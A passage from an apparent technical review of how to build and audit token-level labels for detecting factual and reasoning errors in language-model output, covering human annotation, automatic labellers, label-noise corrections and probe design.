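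Annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. When MQM annotators returned to the same translations two months later, they marked overlapping text in only about 30% of cases. Any shared character counted as a match, so differences in where they placed the boundaries cannot explain the low figure. Two groups using ESA agreed more on serious errors, with recall by segment of 85% for major errors and 68% for minor ones.

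RAGTruth annotators agreed more often, on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. In the finished corpus, 43% of responses contain an error. If both annotators flagged responses at that rate, they would agree on 51% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.83. Agreement was probably higher because annotators can settle most questions of support by checking a short source, while translators can reasonably disagree about style and wording. Niu and colleagues do not say how closely two spans had to match, so the disagreements over spans could come from missed errors, different boundaries or both.

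Annotators can agree with each other and still miss the same errors. To measure how often annotators miss errors, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked the random words in 76% of cases, and ESA annotators in only 56%. ESA annotators scored the original above the damaged version in 86% of cases, so they often noticed damage that they did not mark. ESA's overall score can therefore be more reliable than its marks. The missing marks are a serious weakness for a token-level estimator, because training normally treats unmarked text as correct.

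### Keeping the disagreement as soft labels

A project with several annotators per text can keep only the marks that most of them made, but this discards many real errors. Suppose three annotators each notice 56% of errors, the rate at which ESA annotators noticed planted nonsense, and their misses are independent. A majority vote then keeps 59% of the errors, hardly more than one annotator finds, while at least one of the three marks 91%. Keeping every mark would also keep every false alarm, so averaging the marks into a soft label is a useful compromise.

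The organisers of Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval-2025 workshop, published both soft and hard labels. Participants had to find invented content in language models' answers in 14 languages. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a span has a soft label if at least one annotator marked it, and a hard label if more than half did. *Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) gives an example from the data in which a model is asked what Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for, and answers that "Petra van Stoveren" won a silver medal in Beijing in 2008. "Silver" contradicts the question, but annotators could reasonably differ over whether the misspelt surname is invented content.

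The organisers scored hard labels by character overlap. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains that they scored soft labels by the correlation between a system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each part. The UCSC paper specifies Spearman correlation, which, like AUC, depends only on rank order and so does not measure calibration.

A soft label can also hide why annotators disagreed. The word "opened" in the earlier bridge paragraph had a soft label of 0.25 because one of four annotators included it when marking the date. A correct name would also get 0.25 if one of the four thought it was false, but that disagreement would be about facts rather than boundaries. Storing each annotator's marks along with the averages makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

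Soft labels also depend on which annotators marked the text. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, two ESA groups marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment in the same translations, so a text assigned to the lenient group would appear more accurate. Freitag and colleagues reduced this problem by rotating documents through all twenty possible sets of three translators from their pool of six. Without such rotation, an estimator may learn which texts went to strict annotators.

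Adding annotators only when the first two disagree saves money. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) had two people label each sentence of an answer and used a total of four or six if they disagreed. However, this method doesn't catch errors that both of the first two miss, because they then agree. If each independently notices 56% of errors, both miss 19% of them, and no one else checks those sentences.

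Annotators' mistakes are probably not independent either. After training, the annotators in that project were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two agreed. If their mistakes were independent, two agreeing annotators would be right at least 92% of the time. Many people evidently make the same mistakes on some sentences, so even a soft label of 0 or 1 doesn't prove that a token is correct or wrong.

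A language model could mark likely errors in advance, leaving annotators to confirm, adjust or delete its marks. This should shorten the search for errors, but annotators may trust the model and overlook errors it missed. In ESA, annotators' marks are also meant to guide their final score, so the model's mistakes could influence both the labels and the score. A project can measure this bias by having annotators mark a random share of the texts without suggestions, and by planting errors that the model has not marked.

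Some Mu-SHROOM participants replaced the human annotators with language models. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) gave several models different roles and had them mark the same answer in parallel, to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

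## Labels from language models and automatic tests

Wu and colleagues' workers needed six minutes per answer, and at that rate marking 25,000 answers would take 2,500 hours. For datasets of that size, researchers instead use language models as labellers or, for code, run automatic tests. An automatic labeller is useful only if it has some advantage over the model that wrote the text. It may be a stronger model, or it may have access to web search, tests that a program must pass, or a record of where errors were deliberately inserted.

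### Checking entities with web search

The pipeline of Obeso and colleagues starts with questions that draw out many checkable details. An existing set of 2,280 prompts, LongFact, often produced vague answers, so they built LongFact++, which is ten times larger. Most of its questions cover 1,000 narrow topics in subjects such as law, medicine and history, with twenty questions on each. Another 500 ask for biographies, about 1,000 ask for answers with references, and 500 ask for the background of landmark US court cases. Obeso and colleagues avoided less famous cases because models often refused to discuss them, and a refusal contains few facts to label. The procedure then has five steps:

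1. Add a request for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible to each question, and have the model under study answer it.
2. Give the question and answer to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, and have it copy out every person, organisation, place, date, quantity and citation word for word.
3. Have Claude search the web for each entity and choose a verdict: "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".
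4. Look for each copied entity in the original answer, and discard any that does not match.
5. Label the tokens of an entity as wrong if the verdict was "not supported" or "insufficient information".

The fourth step is there because the labeller, Claude, occasionally returned a verdict on text that the answer did not contain. Obeso and colleagues give the example of a verdict on how much Accel Partners invested in Facebook, for an answer that never mentioned Accel Partners. Matching the text removes such entries, but it doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are right. If the same date occurs twice in an answer, it can also be unclear which occurrence a verdict refers to, because Claude returns the words without their position and the order of the list is the only clue.

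Counting "insufficient information" as wrong is the most debatable choice in the procedure. The instructions tell Claude to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and not to guess, so this verdict will cover many fabricated claims. But a true detail about a little-known person may also be missing from the web, and it would then be counted as wrong.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the pipeline on answers from Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the labeller. The pipeline checked nearly five million entities in 76,849 answers: 65.5% were supported, 22.9% were not, and 11.6% had insufficient information. Counting the last group as wrong would raise the base rate from 22.9% to 34.5%, and a third of the entities labelled "wrong" would be ones the search had neither confirmed nor refuted.

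Some of those entities were unresolved because Gemini gave two different verdicts. Prasad and colleagues had it check every entity twice, independently, and recorded "insufficient information" whenever the verdicts differed. An estimator trained to treat all unresolved entities as errors will partly learn to predict how well documented a fact is. That may still help a reader decide what to look up, but it is not the probability that the fact is false. A cleaner option is to leave unresolved entities out of training, which removes about 7.5 of the 65 entities in an average answer.

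The labeling model doesn't need to search for evidence if the questions come with it. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) used questions from RealTime QA, which publishes questions about recent events. The model under study answered each question twice, once with the evidence in its prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, then compared each answer with the evidence. It gave a verdict on the whole answer and quoted any false parts exactly, and a program matched these quotes to tokens by character overlap. RealTime QA keeps publishing new questions, so the training set can grow without human annotators.

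In each pair, the answer written without the evidence is more likely to contain errors. Fonseca and colleagues train their estimator on signals from inside the model, so it could partly learn to recognise whether the evidence was in the prompt instead of whether the answer contains errors. Measuring its performance separately on answers written with and without the evidence would show how far this happens.

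### Combining several critics

Web search is little help with a slip in algebra. For mathematical solutions, Min and colleagues rely on other models to find the errors. They reserve the strongest, GPT-5 and o3, for labelling test data, because using them on tens of thousands of training examples would cost too much. Four cheaper models act as critics for the training data: o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, the open model QwQ-32B, and R1-Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. The procedure is as follows:

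1. Have GPT-4o-mini write two solutions to each problem.
2. Ask each critic to copy out every wrong passage in a solution without stopping at the first, and repeat this several times.
3. Restore any passage that does not match the solution exactly.
4. Turn the passages into token labels and average them over each critic's repeated readings.
5. Combine the critics' averages into one soft label per token.
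6. Discard solutions whose labels look unreliable.

Critics often misquote the solution, usually by changing the format of a formula or a paragraph break. GPT-4.1 copied 96% of its passages exactly, but R1-Qwen3-8B copied only 27%. To restore the inexact passages, o4-mini receives them with the solution and returns the matching original text. A program checks that each restored passage occurs in the solution and sends failures back, for up to three rounds in total. This raised the share of usable passages from 64.25% to 98.10%. Without restoration, the labels would have come mostly from the critics that quote well, which may not be the best at finding errors.

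The simplest way to combine critics is to give them equal weight. Min and colleagues also learned a weight for each critic from a small validation set with reference labels. If a_ik is the share of critic k's readings that flagged token i, and s_i is the reference label, they choose the weights w_k that minimise the average over tokens of

(s_i − Σ_k w_k a_ik)², with Σ_k w_k = 1

The learned weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, which leaves about 0.01 for R1-Qwen3-8B. If o4-mini flags a token in three of four readings, GPT-4.1 flags it in one of four, and the other two models never flag it, equal weights give a soft label of (0.75 + 0.25) / 4, or 0.25. The learned weights give 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25, or about 0.53, just above the threshold of 0.5 at which Min and colleagues count a token as wrong.

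The table gives the F1 score, in percent, of the combined labels against those of GPT-5 and o3, for solutions that contain errors.

| Critics | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| Without R1-Qwen3-8B | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini only | 70.0 | 78.8 |

Every weak critic made the labels worse when the critics were weighted equally, but the number of critics hardly mattered with learned weights. This is probably because o4-mini's learned weight is 0.60, while the other three critics' weights total 0.40. If each critic gives the same verdict every time it reads a solution, o4-mini's verdict alone determines the label, whereas with equal weights at least three of the four critics must flag a token for its score to exceed 0.5. Under the learned weights, the other critics can change the label only where o4-mini's own readings disagree.

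Even so, detectors trained on o4-mini's labels alone did worse than those trained on the weighted combination. This is probably because training uses the soft labels, which preserve disagreement from the other critics that a threshold would hide.

OpenAI makes GPT-5 and o3, as well as the two critics with the largest weights. Part of o4-mini's weight, and of the gain in agreement from 60.2 to 78.2, may therefore come from these models sharing a tendency to mark longer or shorter passages. However, the weights stayed almost the same when Min and colleagues learned them from a second set of problems, so they do not depend on one sample.

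In the last step, Min and colleagues discarded a solution if its final answer was wrong but no critic found an error, or if no token reached a combined score of 0.5. About 49,000 solutions remained, and they added a small number without errors. Both rules keep clearly mislabelled text out of the training set, but they also remove the wrong solutions whose errors are hardest to find. The estimator therefore learns mainly from errors that the critics can already detect.

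### Repairing code until it passes its tests

Tests show whether a program works but not which part is wrong. As with the digit-rotating function, Gros and Devanbu get the location from the smallest successful repair. They collected 1,775 programming problems from four datasets and had two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write a program for each. They then followed these steps:

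1. Run the program on tests that the model has not seen. If it passes them all, label every token correct.
2. If it fails, give it to o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 together with the failed tests, fuller instructions and a reference solution, if there is one. Ask for the smallest change that works, using several prompts, some for a full rewrite and some for a local edit.
3. Compare the program with the smallest repair that passes or, failing that, with the reference solution, and label the differences as errors. If there is neither, discard the program.

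This labeller has an unusual advantage because the repairing models are given the tests and often a correct solution. They don't have to determine whether the program is correct, and only repairs that pass the tests can become labels.

Across both models, the procedure found a patch for 61% of the failed programs. The repairing models produced 82% of those patches, and the rest came from reference solutions. The success rate varied greatly by dataset, as the figures for GPT-4o show.

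| Dataset | Programs | Failed the tests | Failures with a patch | Failure rate before discarding | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 25 | 24 (96%) | 15% | 15% |
| MBPP+ | 356 | 83 | 80 (96%) | 23% | 23% |
| RepoCod sample | 200 | 151 | 149 (99%) | 76% | 75% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 694 | 293 (42%) | 66% | 45% |
| All | 1,775 | 953 | 546 (57%) | 54% | 40% |

Gros and Devanbu discarded 407 programs by GPT-4o that two stronger models could not repair. Of these, 401 were for LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems that has no reference solutions to use in place of a repair. After the discards, GPT-4o appears to solve 55% of LiveCodeBench problems, although it solves only 34%. An estimator calibrated on the remaining programs would be too confident about new ones. The hardest errors are also missing from both the training and the test data.

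A project could reduce this bias by keeping the discarded programs and labeling each one wrong at the response level, since the tests show that it contains an error but not where. Multiple-instance learning can use such labels in training. Including these programs when calibrating the estimator's scores for whole programs would also restore the true failure rate.

Falling back on reference solutions avoids discarding examples, but comparing outputs with those solutions gives cruder labels. In the RepoCod sample, drawn from popular GitHub projects, 84 of the 149 patches for GPT-4o came from reference solutions.

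Errors in the tests can cause errors in the labels. If the tests miss a bug, every token in the program gets the label "correct". HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reduce this risk by adding tests to two older datasets. Correct code can also be labeled as wrong, because some RepoCod tests are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next. Gros and Devanbu removed problems with flaky tests but still saw some inconsistent results. They also describe their patches as only approximately minimal, and suspect that no general method could prove a given patch is the smallest possible.

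### Planting errors in correct text

The opposite approach starts from true text and adds errors to it. FAVA, a model that finds and corrects factual errors, was trained on passages with inserted errors. Obeso and colleagues instead used inserted errors to test their search-backed labeller. They had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation, so that the labeller could not rely on its memory of the articles. A language model then inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates, wrong numbers and misattributed quotations, and they recorded the position of each one. The labeller found about four in five of the 904 errors inserted across 100 passages.

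Planted errors have nearly complete labels, because the only unrecorded errors are those already in the source and any introduced during rephrasing. With a natural response, nobody can be sure that the unmarked text is correct. Planting also lets researchers produce as many examples of a rare type of error as they want.

Planted errors differ from natural ones in ways that an estimator could exploit. Suppose someone changes the Forth Bridge's opening year from 1890 to 1896 in a paragraph written by a model that reliably gives the correct year. That model would give "96" a low probability. When a model makes a mistake itself, it has usually given the wrong token a fairly high probability. A probe on the model's hidden states could therefore do well on planted errors by learning to detect surprising tokens, without learning much about truth.

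Planted errors also differ from a model's own errors in the text that follows them. A model that has wrongly written 1896 may then say that construction took fourteen years, which is consistent with its mistake. A paragraph edited to include the wrong date would still contain the original "eight years", and the contradiction would reveal the error. Having the model continue the paragraph from the planted date would solve this problem, but the new text would need labels too.

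Whoever plants the errors also decides how many there are and what kind. Min and colleagues criticise synthetic errors for following a limited set of patterns that may not match the errors models make in practice, so they label natural solutions instead. Obeso and colleagues likewise expect natural errors to be subtler than planted ones, and facts from Wikipedia to be easier to check than the claims in a typical model's answer. Neither group trained an estimator on planted errors to measure any loss in performance. Their arguments still justify preferring natural errors for training where they are available, and using planted ones mainly to measure how many errors a labeller misses.

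### What a thousand labelled responses cost

Obeso and colleagues call their labelling expensive but give no figure. The estimates below combine the procedures above with list prices from 2025, when the models were current. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The corresponding prices were $2 and $8 for GPT-4.1, $1.10 and $4.40 for o4-mini, and $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4. Output includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Google also charged $35 per thousand requests that used web search. The token counts and the numbers of readings and repair attempts are assumptions.

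| Method | Assumed work | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Gemini lists 65 entities (3,000 tokens in, 4,000 out), then makes 14 search-backed checks (3,000 in, 1,500 out each) | $800 |
| Critics | Four readings each by GPT-4.1 (1,500 in, 500 out) and o4-mini (1,500 in, 3,000 out), and two restorations by o4-mini (2,000 in, 1,000 out) | $100 |
| Code repair | For each failed program, two attempts each by o4-mini (3,000 in, 4,000 out) and Claude (3,000 in, 1,500 out) | $75 |
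| Planted errors | Claude rephrases a passage and then inserts errors (1,500 in, 1,000 out each time) | $40 |
| Crowd worker | One person marks and corrects a short answer, at the $1.65 that Wu and colleagues paid | $1,650 |

The fourteen checks follow the procedure of Prasad and colleagues, who sent entities to Gemini in batches of ten and checked everything twice. The estimate for critics includes only the best two critics, because the other two did not improve the weighted labels. For code, the cost is per thousand programs kept. At GPT-4o's failure and repair rates, a project must try to repair about 700 failed programs to keep a thousand programs in total. None of the figures includes writing the original responses or running the tests.

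The search fee is $490 of the $800, so checking each entity only once would cut the total to about $420. Token prices matter more for the critics. If every output were twice as long, the critics' cost would rise from $100 to about $180, and the search-backed method's from $800 to about $1,050. The order of the methods by cost would stay the same.

These costs per response are not directly comparable because the responses differ. An answer with 65 entities contains far more to check than a short mathematical solution, and web search costs only a little over a cent per entity. The crowd workers' answers were also short, so the cost gap between people and web search would be wider for texts of the same length. Search is still the most expensive automatic method per response, but neither critics without search nor tests can really replace it for open-ended factual answers.

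A trained estimator can also replace the labeller that produced its training data. Prasad and colleagues needed to grade how well a model corrected its own false statements during further training. They estimated that grading 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would cost about $344,064. This equals the price of 32,768 search-backed requests per step at $35 per thousand, so the estimate probably leaves out the cost of tokens. Grading with probes trained on Gemini's earlier verdicts cost about $3,818 in computing.

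A project with several models saves the most by labelling one model's answers and using them for all the models. A program runs each of the other models on the text of the labelled answers, records its hidden states, and converts the labels' stored character positions to that model's token positions. Obeso and colleagues trained an estimator for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUC was within 0.02 of the AUC of an estimator trained on Mistral's own answers.

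Obeso and colleagues used 8,000 long answers for each of their two main models. Labelling that many at $800 per thousand would cost $6,400, so separate training sets for five models would cost $32,000. Models that share a training set still need their own labelled test answers, because each makes its own mistakes. With 1,000 test answers per model, the total for five models would be $36,000 with separate training sets and $10,400 with a shared one, about 70% less. Obeso and colleagues have published their labelled answers, so a project that accepts their definition of an error may need to pay only for the test labels.

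## Auditing the labels and working out the effect of their errors

A project that reuses published labels or generates new ones with a language model inherits the labeller's mistakes. The estimator learns these mistakes in training, and its test score counts agreement with them as correct. An audit estimates how common the mistakes are, either by having a person relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, or by planting known errors in correct text and counting how many the labeller finds.

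### Three audits

Obeso and colleagues tried both methods on their LongFact++ labels. For the blind check, a human annotator looked up 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with Claude's verdict on 42 (84%). The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 72% to 92%. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take about 200 entities.

Eight disagreements are also too few to show which way Claude tends to err, and wrongly flagging a true date has different effects from passing a false one. An auditor can learn more by drawing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged entities. Some of the eight disagreements may have been the human annotator's mistakes. The sample came only from entities that Claude had extracted, so finding errors it never extracted requires someone to read whole passages.

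The planted errors fill that gap. Claude found 729 of the 904 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it extracted. It missed the other 175 errors because it did not extract the altered entities, and it flagged every altered entity it did extract.

Neither rate can be applied directly to natural answers. The labeller may do worse on them because they are harder to check than Wikipedia facts. But the test passages contained about nine planted errors each, and Claude's instructions count an entity as correct only if it fits its sentence. If the auditor changed "Forth Bridge" to "Tay Bridge" and Claude also flagged "John Fowler", the audit would count the second flag as a false alarm, although it is defensible. Such cases could make the 15.8% false-alarm rate too high.

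Min and colleagues had people rate the labels for their detector, TokenHD, from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the marked passages contain errors) and completeness (whether the marks cover the major errors). The labels on mathematics and science solutions averaged 4.69 for accuracy and 4.57 for completeness, or 4.63 overall. Those on code averaged 4.40 for accuracy and 4.69 for completeness, or 4.55 overall.

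These ratings are encouraging but don't give an error rate. An average of 4.6 could mean that 60% of solutions scored 5 and the rest 4, or that 90% scored 5 and the rest 1. The raters saw the marks before judging them, which makes errors that the marks missed easier for the raters to miss too. They also had help from another language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro. They rated the test labels from GPT-5 and o3, not the labels from cheaper critics that were used to train the detector.

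GPT-5 and o3, which labelled the test data, did not fully agree with each other. Against their combined labels on Math-500, GPT-5 alone had an F1 of 87% and o3 had 82%. It is fairer to compare a detector's F1 with these figures than with 100%.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an answer set contains 1,000 entities and 200 of them are wrong. At the planted-error rates, Claude would flag 161 of the 200 wrong entities and 126 of the 800 correct ones, so 56% of its flags (161 of 287) would be right.

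This figure assumes that Claude extracts every correct entity. If it misses correct entities as often as altered ones, the figure rises to 61%. Either way, about two in five of the entities labeled wrong in the estimator's training data would be correct.

The same rates can correct an overall error count. If f is the false-flag rate and r the share of errors found, then

true share wrong = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

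In the example, this is (0.287 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158), or 20%. The formula gives an average over many entities but does not show which flags are mistaken.

### The highest AUC that noisy labels allow

AUC against the labels is the chance that a flagged entity gets a higher error score than an unflagged one. Let a be the share of flagged entities that are truly wrong, c the share of unflagged entities that are truly wrong, and A the estimator's AUC against the truth. If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the text, a random pair of one flagged and one unflagged entity falls into one of four cases, depending on whether each entity is truly wrong.

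| Flagged entity is truly | Unflagged entity is truly | Probability of this pair | Chance that the flagged one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | a(1 − c) | A |
| wrong | wrong | ac | 1/2 |
| correct | correct | (1 − a)(1 − c) | 1/2 |
| correct | wrong | (1 − a)c | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

AUC against the labels = (a − c) × A + (1 − a + c) / 2

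*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves an equivalent result. A perfect estimator has A = 1, so its AUC against the labels is (1 + a − c) / 2. No estimator can exceed this if the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the text.

In the example, a is 0.56. If the 39 missed errors were counted as correct, c would be 39/713, or 0.05, and the ceiling would be 0.75. The third column of the next table repeats this calculation for other base rates. The ceiling peaks at about 0.82, when roughly half the entities are wrong, and falls at higher or lower base rates.

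| Entities truly wrong | Flags that are right | Ceiling if missed errors count as correct | Ceiling if missed errors go unscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 69% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 77% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 84% | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The last column is closer to what Obeso and colleagues measured, because their AUC covers only extracted entities and every error missed in the audit was one Claude had not extracted. With c at zero, the limit of 0.82 no longer holds at every base rate, but the limit at a base rate of 20% is still only 0.78. Their best probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.90 on the original LongFact questions and 0.93 on LongFact++.

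### Why the reported AUC is higher

The simplest explanation is that the model made more mistakes than the example assumes. For a ceiling of 0.90, about 39% of the extracted entities would have to be truly wrong, and Claude would then flag about 48% of them. In the larger dataset of Prasad and colleagues, 34.5% of entities were unsupported or unresolved, though that dataset used a different answering model and labeller. Obeso and colleagues published their labels, so anyone can check this explanation by counting the flags.

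Another possibility is that Claude raises fewer false alarms on natural answers than on passages full of planted errors. If 20% of the extracted entities were wrong, a false-flag rate of about 6% would be low enough to allow an AUC of 0.90. The rate may be lower on natural answers because errors are crowded together in the test passages, but it could also be higher because the test passages contain Wikipedia facts, which are easy to check.

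The remaining explanation allows labeling mistakes to depend on the text. Because the pipeline counts "insufficient information" as wrong, many of the false flags will fall on true but obscure facts. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions in hidden states corresponding to whether a model knows an entity. A probe could use such a signal to predict Claude's false flags, which would raise its measured AUC without making it any better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

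*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with answer length. When the labels were based on word overlap with a reference answer, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score looked competitive with real methods. It ranked last when the labels came from language-model judges, whose verdicts depended less on length. Label errors unrelated to the scores pull every method's result towards 0.5, but errors that share a cause with the scores favour some methods over others. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that deliberately choosing the correctness measure can improve a given method's rank.

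Changing the labeller did not lower the probes' scores. On 224 test answers, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.91 against labels from Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.92 against labels from the stronger Claude Opus 4. The probe for the 70B model had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94. Quirks of one labelling model are therefore unlikely to explain the high scores, but two models from the same company, both relying on web search, could easily share a tendency to label obscure facts as errors.

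The probes with adapters reached an AUC of about 0.88 on mathematics problems with known answers, where the labels don't depend on search. This is better evidence that the probes learned something about truth. All three explanations probably contribute to the 0.90, but the existing audits can't show how much each one contributes.

To test directly whether the probe has learned Claude's habits, people could verify a sample of entities, keep only the true ones, and compare the probe's scores for those Claude flagged and those Claude did not. If the probe has not learned these habits, a flagged true entity will score higher than an unflagged one only half the time. With 56% of flags right, even a perfect detector of real errors would need to rank the flagged true entities higher about 77% of the time to reach an AUC of 0.90. A weaker detector would need to do so even more often.

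Repeated labelling gives another estimate of the ceiling. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, calculate the best possible AUC from soft labels. If s and s′ are the soft labels of two randomly chosen entities and q is the average soft label, then

best AUC = 1 − average of min{s(1 − s′), s′(1 − s)} / (2q(1 − q))

Suppose a fifth of entities have a soft label of 0.8 and the rest have 0.05. The average soft label is then 0.2 and the average minimum is 0.04, so the best AUC is 1 − 0.04/0.32 = 0.875.

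This calculation treats soft labels as true probabilities. Averages of three or four verdicts are too coarse for that and too often exactly 0 or 1, which makes the ceiling look too high. Ushio and colleagues extend the method to distorted soft labels, provided that the distortion preserves their order and some yes-or-no labels are available to correct it. But if those labels come from the same labeller, the ceiling measures how predictable the labeller is. A labeller that always flags obscure true claims as errors is very predictable, so a high ceiling from this method and a low one from the audit rates would suggest shared systematic errors.

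### Merging span labels into a response label

A project that wants one label per response may call a response wrong if any of its entities is flagged. With a false-flag rate of 15.8%, the probability that a response with 30 correct entities has no flags is 0.842³⁰, or about 0.6%, so nearly every fully correct long response would be labeled wrong.

False flags probably cluster in answers on obscure subjects, so the real figure would be somewhat higher. Even so, the false-flag rate would have to be about 0.35% for 90% of such responses to have no false flags.

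Raising the threshold doesn't fix the rule. A response with thirty correct entities gets 4.7 false flags on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Replacing one of those entities with a real error raises the expected number of flags by less than one, so the counts for correct and slightly wrong responses overlap almost completely. A separate check of the whole response, or a human review of its flags, gives more reliable response labels. The corrected share of wrong entities is enough for comparing the accuracy of whole sets of answers.

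### Reducing the damage

Averaging several labellers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three labellers each wrongly flag 15.8% of correct entities, independently, a majority vote wrongly flags only 6.7%. But if all three search the same web pages and find nothing about a minor historical figure, voting doesn't help. Labellers from different companies with access to different sources are therefore more useful than repeated runs of one model. For errors that labellers fail to extract, pooling their lists helps more than voting. Two labellers that each overlook 19% of errors, independently, would both overlook only about 4% of them.

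Obeso and colleagues also limit the harm that missed errors do in training. They weight tokens inside extracted entities ten times as heavily as other tokens, so a high score on an error that Claude missed adds little to the training loss.

When the error rates are known, training can correct for them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the usual loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, with one whose average over the noisy labels equals the loss on the true ones. Let L_wrong and L_correct be an entity's loss under each label, m the chance that the labeller passes a wrong entity as correct, and f the false-flag rate. The corrected losses are:

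- for a flagged entity, [(1 − f) × L_wrong − m × L_correct] / (1 − m − f)
- for an unflagged entity, [(1 − m) × L_correct − f × L_wrong] / (1 − m − f)

For extracted entities in the planted-error test, m is 0 and f is 0.158. A flagged entity therefore keeps its ordinary loss, and an unflagged one gets 1.19 × L_correct − 0.19 × L_wrong. Truly correct entities are flagged 15.8% of the time, but on average the subtracted term exactly cancels the effect of these false flags, leaving a loss of L_correct.

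The method requires that m and f add up to less than 1, and that a labeller's chance of error depend only on whether the entity is truly wrong. Natarajan and colleagues met the second condition by flipping labels at random, and reached over 88% accuracy on one artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. They also found that a project can tune the rates on held-out data if it doesn't know them in advance, and that weighting the two labels differently can work too.

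The condition fails when annotators wrongly flag obscure true claims more often than familiar ones. A correction based on the average rate of wrong flags is then too small for the obscure claims and too large for the familiar ones.

The requirements are looser if the estimator only has to rank outputs by their chance of being wrong. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for a broad range of label noise that depends on the text, ranking examples by their chance of being labeled "wrong" gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of being wrong. Under such noise, an estimator can learn the right order from enough noisy labels.

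If a labeller wrongly flags obscure claims more often than familiar ones, a safer claim can be more likely to get a flag than a riskier one. Suppose the labeller flags every false claim. If an obscure claim has a 10% chance of being false and the labeller flags 60% of such claims when they are true, its chance of being flagged is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%. A familiar claim with a 40% chance of being false and a 5% false-flag rate has a 43% chance of being flagged. A reader using an estimator that learned these labels perfectly would therefore check the obscure claim first, even though it is less likely to be false.

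Only labels from a different source can expose that kind of mistake, so the most useful remedy is a small, carefully checked test set. If people check 500 entities and find 100 wrong, an AUC of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from 0.80. The interval is somewhat wider if many entities come from the same answers. These checked entities can also be used to estimate the labeller's error rates for a corrected loss and to test whether the estimator has learned the labeller's systematic errors. The checkers need to work without seeing the original labels and to record "cannot tell" separately from "false".

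Some tasks allow a test set without label noise. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) generate problems that have exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, so a program can check every number in the output. Across more than 50 models, confidence scores based on token probabilities often failed to distinguish correct elements from incorrect ones, even where they ranked whole lines better. Label noise cannot have caused this failure. Such tasks are good for checking an estimator's fine-grained ranking, but they contain no obscure people or disputed dates, so factual text still needs a human-checked sample.

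## Building and training a token-level estimator

Once the labels are good enough to use, building the estimator requires choosing the model that reads the text, the layer that produces the score and the loss that penalises mistakes. These choices also determine whether the estimator can flag an error while the language model is still generating text.

### What reads the text

An estimator needs the least extra compute when it uses hidden states from the model that wrote the answer. That model already computes a hidden state h_i for every token, so a linear probe, p_i = σ(w · h_i + b), adds only one weighted sum per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters. The model computes h_i only after choosing token i, in the step that produces the next token, so the probe's warning comes one token late. An interface can still use the warning to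 highlight a false name, but not to stop the model from generating the name's first token.

Obeso and colleagues use 95% depth, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The best layer may be lower. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* argues that early layers lack abstract meaning and that the last ones specialise in predicting the next token. Its automatic search chose layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's results warrant caution, however, because every probe's AUC matches its accuracy to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures.

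A project can choose which layer to use by training a probe on its own data at every fourth layer and keeping the one that does best on validation answers. The training is quick, but the hidden states for 8,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 65 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number.

A linear probe can use only what the frozen model already makes easy to read. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) relaxes this by adding small trainable matrices to the model's weights. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a weight matrix W, it now computes

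W x + B A x

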